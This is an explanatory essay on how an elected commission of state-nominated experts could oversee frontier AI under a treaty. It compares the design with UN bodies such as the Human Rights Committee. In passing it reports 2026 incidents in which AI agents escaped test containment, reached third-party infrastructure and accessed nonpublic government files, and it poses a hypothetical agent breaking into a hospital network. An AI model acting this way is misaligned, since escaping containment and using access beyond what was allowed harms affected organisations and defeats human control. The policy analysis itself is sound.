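# An elected commission of state-nominated experts as the overseer of frontier AI under an international treaty

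## What international oversight of frontier AI would involve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of training and testing them. These systems, called models, can write text and computer code and answer questions in most fields. With access to other software, a model can also work as an agent, which carries out long series of steps on a computer without a person approving each one. The few companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are mostly in the United States or China. International oversight would mean that governments agree on rules for training and testing these models and appoint a body outside any single government to apply them. As of December 2026, governments have not done this.

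Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it behaves. Training is expensive and needs a lot of physical equipment, so an outsider has some chance of noticing it. The trained weights, however, are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out.

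Which models count as frontier also changes quickly. A leading model may be ordinary within months, so a rule that listed models by name would be out of date almost as soon as diplomats drafted it.

### The vocabulary of treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states. It binds only the states that accept it, called states parties, however much the conduct of other states matters to them. Signing is usually not enough to become a party, because most governments must also ratify the treaty, which often requires parliament's approval.

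Companies would not be parties to a treaty on frontier AI. If the treaty required safety tests, each state party would be responsible for making the developers on its territory run them, using existing national law or passing new law. Oversight can therefore fail either between the treaty and the government or between the government and the company.

Complex treaties create institutions. The conference of the parties is the meeting of all the states that have joined the treaty, and it elects officers, sets the budget and amends the rules. The best-known one, under the UN climate convention, meets once a year. The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare these meetings, keep the records and receive documents from governments. Between conferences, only the secretariat and any other bodies the treaty creates are at work.

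Some treaties begin as framework conventions, in which states first accept general duties and institutions, then negotiate detailed obligations later. Governments did this on climate, adopting a convention in 1992 and binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

### Six tasks and their deadlines

Oversight of frontier AI consists of six tasks: set thresholds, receive incident reports, test models, verify limits on training, decide whether a rule was broken, and respond. No government has agreed to a timetable for any of them. The deadlines below are estimates based on the fact that developers now replace their leading models within weeks or months.

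A threshold fixes which systems a rule covers and when heavier duties begin. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models before release against two levels of cybersecurity risk, High and Critical, according to Biometric Update. The company set those levels and can change them, whereas under a treaty someone else would set them. A threshold can also be based on compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The Indian Express column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* proposes independent testing before release for every model above an agreed compute threshold. Developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they keep learning to get more capability from the same amount, so a compute threshold becomes outdated. Either kind of threshold would need review every few months, with urgent changes made within weeks. An annual conference of the parties would be too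 slow, because it would mostly be voting on levels meant for models that were no longer on the market.

Diplomacy has so far moved much more slowly than AI. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on information security first met in 2004 and produced its 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in 2015. The norms are still voluntary. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column by the same writer, concludes that such a process cannot keep pace with a technology whose capabilities change every few months.

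Incident reports need the shortest deadline. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on his country's Medicare statistics portal. The developer was in one country and the affected system in another, and neither government had treaty rules on whom to inform, or when. An Australian review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. To be useful, a first alert must arrive within hours, while other operators can still check their own systems and cut off access. A fuller account could follow within days. The column on renaming AI proposes a shared international registry and reports "within a fixed period", but does not specify the period.

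Testing a model means finding out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get round them. Evaluators have only the weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and every extra week costs the developer money. An evaluator new to the system will spend much of that time learning how it works. Permanent access would help with this, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving independent evaluators such access to the company's systems, on the same footing as employees. One round of tests is also not enough. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University whose work Biometric Update summarises, argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and should be revisited after each update or safeguard failure.

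The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened while developers were testing their systems, before any customer had them. A duty that begins at release would have come too late, and some of the testing would have to start during training.

Suppose next that the states parties had agreed to announce every large training run in advance, as the column in The Indian Express also proposes. Verification means gathering and checking evidence that they do so. A verifier might compare the runs a government has announced with the number of advanced chips in its data centres and the electricity they draw, and ask about any gap. The column calls chips the principal physical choke point in the industry, which is fair, but chips and their users can be in different countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November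 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. A treaty verifier who counted only the chips on a party's own soil would miss those rented abroad. The check also has to happen during the run, either continuously or within days of a warning sign, because once the run is over the weights exist and the verifier can only report what has happened.

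Somebody must then decide whether a rule was broken. In another of the 2026 cases, Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached third-party systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. If a treaty required states parties to make developers contain their models during tests, whether the state had breached it would depend on what its government had demanded of the company, whether it had checked, and what it did afterwards. Whoever decides has to establish the facts, hear the state concerned and apply the text. That takes time, and a government that feels rushed will dispute the outcome. But a finding that takes two years will concern a model that nobody uses any more, though it might still settle what the rule means for later cases. To affect the model in question, a provisional finding would have to come within weeks.

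The overseer would normally respond after making a finding, but in an emergency it may have to act first. In June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody for 18 days. Biometric Update observes that the episode left unclear what evidence the restriction was based on and how anyone could review it. If the danger is immediate, a suspension has to take effect within hours or days. The review has to come almost as quickly, because 18 days is a noticeable share of the time a leading model stays in the lead. An international body would also have to persuade the national government to act, whereas in this case the US government could give orders directly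 to a company on its own territory.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

Concern about these gaps rose sharply over the summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. The Australian and Anthropic cases followed. More than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its advance, according to The Indian Express.

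On 21 September 2026, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and add that countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and look into founding a new international institution, which would set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

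The statement covers the six tasks only in part. The new institution would set standards, which presumably includes thresholds. It would "enable" verification, which could mean that someone else carries it out. Companies and independent evaluators would still do the testing, and governments would share incident reports with each other. The signatories do not say who would decide whether a rule was broken, and the only response they mention is a meeting of states. They may have left these points vague to make the statement easier to sign. The statement is not binding. It creates no agency and names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has welcomed it.

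Counts of the signatories vary. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, gives 22 countries. The official list has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one name is that of Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. That makes 20 countries and the Commission:

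- from Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
- from the rest of the world, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The statement remains open to others, but the United States, China, Britain, France and India have not signed. France's absence is a little odd, since President Emmanuel Macron was among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week. The absence of the United States and China limits the call most, because a treaty among the present signatories would not bind the governments that have most of the frontier developers on their territory.

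Singapore, one of the signatories, has gone further. Five days after the launch, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He suggested the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material, as a model for verification. He acknowledged that distrust between countries is an obstacle, and he would start modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, has endorsed the idea, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration in favour of negotiations by 23 November. The General Assembly's next step is an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December.

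The United States has refused the premise. At the Security Council in September, in the chamber where Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of the dangers, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, as The Indian Express recounts. Days later President Donald Trump presented a voluntary accord with technology companies, which pledged internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding". In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he declared that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in words that VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.)

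Trump has not been entirely consistent on this. In a Fox News interview during the same trip, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both want AI regulated for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The two statements are compatible if he means rules that Washington and Beijing settle between themselves, which would still leave no room for a treaty body with authority over American companies.

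China has been more supportive of the UN but so far has committed itself to just as little. Asked in September whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China supports the UN as the main channel and would also continue the bilateral dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, and Beijing has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation. None of this shows whether China would let outsiders examine a Chinese developer's models or data centres.

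The US-China dialogue is the only channel that includes both leading AI powers and deals specifically with AI risk. Its first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had promised another meeting by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two should "harbor no illusions" about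 their differences.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. The Taiwanese daily UDN gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the session as upcoming in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of it since. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

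According to Bessent, Trump and Xi did reach one understanding in Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as relayed in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), describes no specific safety mechanism. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents also have yet to name anyone to do the monitoring.

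National law provides some of this oversight. California and the European Union impose binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, while the US federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. A government can set a threshold, demand a test or order a shutdown within its own borders, and the June directive shows how quickly it can do so. But it cannot easily convince a rival state that its own developers are following the rules, or find out whether the rival's developers are. If states conclude a treaty, who should perform the six tasks?

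## How an elected expert commission works

One possible overseer is a commission of experts. States nominate and elect the members, but each member serves as an individual whom no government may instruct. States have created bodies of this kind for human rights, narcotic drugs, the seabed and the laws of war. The best known is the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966, "the Covenant").

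### The parts of the design

Governments usually nominate their own nationals, and the treaty lists the qualifications a candidate needs. Some lists are loose, such as the Human Rights Committee's, which requires high moral character and recognised competence in human rights. Thousands of people meet that standard. The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which examines how far a coastal state's rights over the seabed extend, accepts only experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography. In both cases, governments largely decide whether a candidate qualifies. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the legal trade in drugs such as morphine, is a partial exception, because three of its 13 members come from a list that the World Health Organization draws up. An AI treaty could similarly reserve some seats for the nominees of a scientific body.

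In most of these commissions, the states parties elect the members at a meeting by secret ballot, with one vote each. A country with no AI developers would therefore have as much say as the United States. The secret ballot makes it easier for a small state to vote against a powerful state's candidate, but it also hides any vote trading. Some treaties have a smaller body elect the members instead, which changes who influences the result.

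A treaty can make regional balance a consideration or a quota. The Covenant requires states only to consider geography when they vote. The law of the sea convention guarantees each region at least three seats on the continental shelf commission. A quota protects regions that would otherwise win no seats, but a strong candidate from a region that has filled its seats may lose to a weaker one from elsewhere.

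Terms typically last four or five years, and members can usually stand again. Re-election lets a commission keep experienced members, but it also gives those who want to serve again a reason to stay on good terms with the government that has to renominate them. The treaty that created the UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which visits prisons and other places of detention, limits members to one re-election.

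Members serve in a personal capacity, which means they speak for themselves and take no instructions from a government. Without this rule, they would represent their governments as diplomats do. The rule applies to their work on the commission, so a member may also hold a post in a foreign ministry unless the treaty forbids it. The drug treaty is stricter and bars members of the Narcotics Control Board from any position or activity liable to impair their impartiality.

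Most members work part-time and earn their living elsewhere. The Covenant allows for payment from UN funds, but in 2002 the General Assembly cut the honorarium for members of the Human Rights Committee and several similar bodies to one dollar a year. Members still receive travel and living expenses. On the continental shelf commission, the government that nominated a member pays that member's expenses, even though the member is supposed to be independent of it.

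The members meet for only a few weeks at a time, so the secretariat does much of the preparation, such as summarising long submissions and drafting questions. Its staff generally work for the UN or another parent organisation, and the commission cannot decide by itself to hire more.

Commissions differ most in their powers. Almost all can ask governments for information and comment on the answers. Some can also hear complaints or visit sites, and a few make recommendations that have legal effect once a government or another organ acts on them. The way members are elected does not determine which of these powers they have. Governments could elect 18 people the same way they elect the Human Rights Committee and allow them to inspect data centres, or only to write an annual report.

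### Councils, agencies, panels and courts

A council of states is made up of governments, whose officials speak under instruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has such a council, its 35-member Board of Governors. When a council votes to act against a state, the governments in the majority commit themselves politically. An elected commission cannot commit governments in this way, but its members have no trade disputes or military alliances to consider when they decide what happened in a data centre.

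An inspection agency employs full-time professionals under a director-general, who hires and can dismiss them. They go to sites, take measurements and keep instruments running between visits. Most elected commissions work from material that others have collected. A treaty could combine the two designs in the same organisation by giving the fieldwork to employed inspectors and letting an elected commission judge the results.

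A scientific panel looks more like an elected commission. The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, and they serve in a personal capacity. They assess the evidence on AI for all governments but do not rule on whether a particular state has broken a treaty. Shortly before a UN summit in July, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A treaty commission might use the panel's reports as a judge uses expert testimony.

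Judges on an international court are also elected and independent. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the 15 judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms. The court's judgments bind the states in the case, but it can act only when a state brings a dispute or a UN organ asks for an opinion, and it can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A commission can take up a matter on its own initiative and go back to a government several times with further questions, but governments usually give its findings less weight than law.

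Not every body called a "commission" is an elected expert body. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker describes its mandate as practical rather than regulatory, with the aims of expanding access to technology, building trust and narrowing digital divides. States parties did not elect it, and it has no treaty to apply.

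### The Human Rights Committee, step by step

Articles 28 to 45 of the Covenant set out the whole design. Half of the 18 seats are up for election every two years. At least four months before each vote, the UN Secretary-General invites the states parties to nominate candidates within three months. Each state may nominate up to two of its own nationals. At least a month before the election, the Secretary-General circulates an alphabetical list of the candidates, showing which government nominated each one.

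The states parties vote at a meeting in New York, where two thirds of them must be present. To win, a candidate needs the votes of more than half of the states present and voting. If more candidates pass that mark than there are seats, those with the most votes win. If too few pass it, the states vote again.

These rules allow a minority of the parties to elect a member. If a treaty has 150 parties and only 100 attend, the smallest number allowed, a candidate needs 51 votes, just over a third of all the parties. Abstentions would lower the number further, because the Covenant requires a majority only of those who vote.

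No country may have more than one national on the Committee. When they vote, states must also consider geographical distribution and the representation of "the different forms of civilization and of the principal legal systems". There is no formula for this, so the result depends on how states vote and on what their regional groups agree beforehand.

Newly elected members publicly declare that they will act impartially and conscientiously, and they serve for four years. No government can recall a member who displeases it. The Secretary-General can declare a seat vacant if all the other members agree that its holder has stopped doing the work, but a member cannot be removed just for doing the work poorly.

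The Committee needs 12 members present to do business and can decide by a majority of those present, so seven people could in theory adopt a finding. In practice the members try to agree on a text, and those who disagree with a decision on an individual complaint can attach their own opinions.

The Committee's main job is to examine reports from governments. A state party must report within a year of joining and afterwards whenever the Committee asks. The Committee now plans its reviews on an eight-year cycle. It usually begins by sending the government a list of questions, and the written answers then serve as the state's report. Human rights organisations send their own accounts, and members often learn from these what a government has left out. Officials then travel to Geneva and answer questions in public, normally in two three-hour meetings. Members do not take part in examining their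 own countries. Finally, the Committee publishes its concerns and recommendations.

The power to request a report at any time can make the procedure much faster. In October 1992, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, the Committee asked three governments there for special reports and examined them within about a month. A month would be too slow for an AI incident that calls for an alert within hours, but fast enough for a provisional finding on a model still in use.

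The Committee also publishes general comments, which explain how it interprets the articles of the Covenant. An AI commission could publish similar comments on, for example, what "adequate containment" requires during a test. It could revise them as testing improved, without governments having to amend the treaty each time.

Individuals can also complain to the Committee, but only against states that have accepted a separate treaty, the Covenant's first Optional Protocol. The complainant must normally have tried the national courts first. The government has six months to answer, and the members then discuss the case in private, almost always relying only on written submissions. They adopt "views" on whether the state violated the Covenant and, if so, what it should do for the victim. The United States is a party to the Covenant but has not accepted this procedure. China signed the Covenant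 in 1998 but has not ratified it.

Six months can be too long for someone facing execution or deportation, so the Committee's own rules of procedure let it ask a government to delay either one while a case is pending. A member appointed for this purpose can send the request between sessions, sometimes within days. This is the closest the Committee comes to the emergency response that frontier AI would need, but it still relies on the government to carry out the request.

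Under article 41, a state party can also complain about another if both have accepted the procedure. The Committee then offers to help them reach a settlement and, if they don't reach one, reports on the facts within 12 months. If both states consent, it can then appoint a five-person conciliation commission, but they can reject the commission's conclusions. No state used this procedure in the Covenant's first forty years in force. Governments may have been reluctant to invite a complaint in return, and rival AI powers would have the same reason to hesitate.

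The Committee's members and some governments disagree about how far its findings bind a state. The Covenant is binding, including the duties to report and to give victims an effective remedy, but it does not require states to obey the Committee's recommendations or views. The members maintain that their views are an authoritative reading of a binding treaty, and that a state must at least consider them in good faith. Some governments regard the views as advice. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that it should give the Committee's interpretation "great weight" but did not have to follow it. If a government ignores a finding, the Committee can ask again and mention the matter in its annual report to the General Assembly, but it cannot impose a penalty.

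### Six commissions compared

Five other commissions show how much the basic design can vary. They operate under the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, the 1961 drug convention as amended in 1972, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea with its 1994 implementing agreement, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

| Body | Members | Who elects them | Strongest power |
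|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | 18 | States parties to the Covenant | Requires reports from governments and publishes findings on them |
| Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | 25 (10 until the protocol had 50 parties) | States parties to the protocol | Visits places of detention of its own choosing and interviews detainees in private |
| International Narcotics Control Board | 13 | UN Economic and Social Council | Notifies parties that a country has imported more of a drug than its annual estimate allows, after which they must stop further exports, with narrow exceptions |
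| Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf | 21 | States parties to the law of the sea convention | Makes recommendations on seabed limits, which become final and binding if the coastal state sets its limits on that basis |
| Legal and Technical Commission of the International Seabed Authority | 15 in the convention, which the Authority's Council may increase (41 for 2023–2027) | The Authority's Council, an organ of 36 states | Recommends approval of a mining plan, which the Council can reject only by a special two-thirds majority |
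| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | 15 | States that have accepted its competence | Investigates alleged grave breaches of the laws of war between such states without asking for consent again |

Governments agreed in advance that certain technical conclusions of the Narcotics Control Board and the two seabed commissions would have consequences, but they made no such agreement for the Human Rights Committee. When the Board reports that a country has exceeded its estimate for morphine, for example, the other parties have a duty to stop exporting it there, without any order from the Board. If a government submits no estimate, the Board can set one itself.

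An AI treaty could use the same mechanism. Each party would declare how many advanced chips it expected to need, and the others would have to stop exporting chips to it once a commission reported that its purchases had passed the declared figure. The commission would need only trade statistics and the authority to rule on whether the figure had been passed. Whether a model's safeguards are adequate is much more open to argument, so governments would probably be less willing to let an automatic penalty depend on that judgment.

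The Seabed Authority's procedure achieves something similar through its voting rules. A council of states has the final say, but if the experts recommend approving a plan, the council can reject it only by a large majority. If the council doesn't act within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The voting rule favours mining companies because it makes approval hard to overturn. In an AI treaty, states could apply the same rule to recommendations to delay a model's release, so that a few powerful governments could not block a delay by themselves.

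### Who has proposed such a body for AI

Few, if any, AI treaty proposals adopt the whole design. Most focus more on what the rules should be or which tasks an institution should perform than on who its members would be and who would choose them.

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Neither claim depends on an elected commission, since an inspection agency or accredited auditors could also do the checking.

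How powerful a commission would need to be depends partly on what Washington and Beijing each want. If each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, they mainly lack reliable evidence about each other, and a commission that could only establish and publish facts would be useful. If each would rather continue in secret while the other stops, the treaty also needs a penalty that makes cheating unattractive. Governments may not know which situation they are in, and it could change when one of them takes the lead.

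Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. This urgency is a reason to build on institutions that states already know how to set up. Diplomats could copy much of the text for an elected commission from earlier treaties, but states also know how to set up an inspection agency.

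Governments have mentioned the agency model more often, as Singapore's foreign minister did in September. In the same speech, he said a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Electing a commission with one vote per state would be one way to do that, although he did not propose it. The leaders who signed the call for control of frontier AI left the make-up of their proposed institution to later negotiations.

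A framework convention could let governments postpone the choice of whether to accept an elected commission. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for such a treaty on AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would come with protocols on urgent issues, including one on public safety and security. Governments could create an elected commission in such a protocol, and only those that accepted the protocol would be subject to the commission.

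States have already negotiated one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the talks took about two years, and the convention, which countries outside Europe can join, opened for signature in September 2024. Its negotiators gave the follow-up to a conference of the parties and required each party to provide for oversight at home, instead of creating an elected expert body.

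### A reference design

The elected commission is easier to test with a specific example. The following version, the reference design, is illustrative, and no government is known to have proposed it:

- It has 18 part-time experts.
- States parties nominate the candidates and elect the members by secret ballot.
- Members serve renewable four-year terms in a personal capacity.
- A small secretariat supports them.
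- The commission can request information and publish findings.

Most of this list comes from the Human Rights Committee, and the Covenant's rules are a reasonable default for anything the list leaves out. For instance, no two members would share a nationality, and elections would take regional balance into account without setting quotas. The qualifications would have to change, because an AI commission would need people who understand model evaluation, computer security and chips. It would probably also need some lawyers, since finding a breach involves applying a treaty to facts.

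The reference design deliberately gives the commission only modest powers. It can ask a government to explain what happened and can say publicly whether the explanation is convincing, but it cannot enter a data centre, order a test, stop a training run or fine a company. If this version could perform one of the six tasks of oversight, a stronger one should be able to as well. Where it fails, the reason indicates which power or resource is missing.

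Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and enters a hospital network in another country, and both countries are parties to the treaty. The government of the hospital's country informs the commission. The secretariat drafts questions, and the commission sends them to the government of the developer's country. Officials there ask the company for its logs, using whatever powers national law gives them, and decide what to pass on. The commission's members study the reply, question the officials at their next session and vote on a finding. They might conclude that the government had never required the developer to isolate its tests, and had therefore broken the treaty. They publish the finding, and the conference of the parties can take it up.

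In this example, the commission receives the developer's evidence only through the developer's government. It also has to wait for its next session, which could be months away, unless it has authorised a member to act between sessions, as the Human Rights Committee does for urgent cases.

Most real proposals are more ambitious than the reference design. An agency modelled on the IAEA would have its own inspectors, so it would not have to rely on a government's account of what the logs contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training, which would require continuous checks on computing power rather than answers to occasional questions. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog builds on China's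 initiative and proposes a treaty-based World AI Cooperation Organization, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The organization would also help countries obtain the technology, which might persuade states without frontier developers to join. The reference design offers those states a vote and a chance to nominate a candidate, but no technology.

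## Credibility and legitimacy: being believed and being accepted

In the reference design, the commission cannot force anyone to do anything, so its findings matter only if others take them seriously. That depends partly on credibility and partly on legitimacy, and a body can have either without the other. Credibility is the degree to which rival states, developers and the public have reason to believe the findings. Legitimacy is the degree to which those subject to the commission accept its right to decide.

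Suppose researchers at a university compare satellite images with electricity records and show that a government failed to announce a large training run. They publish their method, and other laboratories reproduce the result. Most governments would probably believe them. But no state has given the researchers any authority, so the accused government has no duty to answer their questions, and other governments have never agreed to act on what they find.

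The UN Commission on Human Rights had the opposite problem. Its members were 53 governments, rather than experts like those on the Human Rights Committee, and the Economic and Social Council elected them under the proper rules. In 2005 the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, wrote that states had been seeking seats to protect themselves from criticism, and that the result was a "credibility deficit". The General Assembly replaced the commission the following year. An elected AI commission could lose credibility too if, say, the Chinese government assumed that members from countries allied with the United States would clear any American developer.

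Legitimacy and credibility affect each other. A government that rejects the commission's right to ask questions will hand over as little as it can. The commission then misses more breaches, and rival governments that know this give its findings less weight.

### What a clearance is worth

Much of a commission's work would be reporting that it had found nothing wrong. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much such a report should reassure a rival. The figures here are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI.

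Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has broken a limit on training. The commission investigates and reports no breach. The rival believes that the commission catches 80% of real breaches and wrongly accuses 5% of states that have complied. In 100 such cases, the commission would miss four of the 20 breaches and clear 76 of the 80 states that had complied. Four of its 80 clearances would be wrong, so the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach falls from 20% to 5%.

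If the commission catches only 30% of breaches, it misses 14 of the 20. It still clears 76 compliant states, so 14 of its 90 clearances are wrong. The investigation therefore barely reduces the rival's doubt, to about 16%.

A skilled commission can have almost the same problem if the rival suspects it of favouritism. Suppose its staff catch 80% of breaches, but the rival thinks the members suppress half of all findings against this state, whether or not they are correct.

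| What the rival believes about the commission | Chance of a breach after a clearance | Chance of a breach after an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of breaches | 5% | 80% |
| Catches 30% of breaches | 16% | 60% |
| Catches 80%, but buries half of its adverse findings | 13% | 80% |

Favouritism ruins the credibility of the commission's clearances but leaves its accusations as believable as before. A treaty meant to reassure rivals depends more on credible clearances than on credible accusations.

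A few percentage points of doubt about other states can decide whether a state holds back. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the race between the AI powers to the stag hunt from game theory. If every hunter stays at his post, the party catches a stag and eats for days, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but he will settle for a hare if he stops trusting the others to stay.

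Suppose that joint restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing is worth 9 whatever the rival does, and restraint while the rival races is worth nothing. The state should then hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. Without a commission it is 80% sure, so it races. The commission that catches 30% of breaches makes it 84% sure, so it still races and, under these assumptions, gains nothing from the commission. The one that catches 80% makes it 95% sure, which is enough for it to hold back.

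Landemore and Tang conclude that restraint needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that the independent evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could be that witness, because the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. A rival company would have little reason to trust the evaluators' findings, and a rival government would have even less.

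A government that is more suspicious at the start is harder to reassure. If it puts the chance of a breach at 50%, it would still put it at about 17% after a clearance from the better commission. A second clearance would lower that to about 4%, but only if the second investigation could have caught what the first one missed. If both relied on the same incomplete ministry logs, the second would add very little.

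### The case for election

The argument for electing the commission starts from the claim that states accept bodies they help choose. A government that has nominated candidates, bargained over the list and voted cannot easily dismiss the commission as imposed by foreigners.

But a government can take part in a vote and still reject the result. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The selection had been fairly careful. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The United States and Paraguay still voted against the list, even though the panel had no power to rule on any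 state's conduct. Washington had asked for the recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

A defender of elections could reply that the United States never agreed to the panel, whereas a party to an AI treaty would have accepted the voting rules when it joined. The history of the drug convention provides some support for this. In 2001 the Economic and Social Council declined to re-elect the American member of the International Narcotics Control Board, but the United States stayed in the convention and later got another American elected. Elections may therefore help keep states in a treaty they have joined, though they are much less likely to persuade a reluctant state to ratify.

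Equal votes are also supposed to bring in states without an AI industry, many of which want a say. Before the vote on the scientific panel, Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and called for their "fair inclusion" in AI governance. Newsday reported that Guterres defended the panel in similar terms, saying it would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity.

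A vote may not bring a country much influence. At a UN summit in July, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". She began by conceding that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker. Under the reference design, a government would help elect nine members every two years but could not instruct them. A country that mainly wanted chips or access to models might not think this makes joining worthwhile.

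Countries without AI developers have interests that the leading powers may overlook. An AI agent can break into a hospital in a country that has never trained a model, and a commission whose members all came from AI powers might not treat the case as urgent. These countries also buy AI services. If they had helped elect the commission, they might be more willing to keep a model out of their public services after the commission found against it. Their support would help even if the commission could not impose penalties itself.

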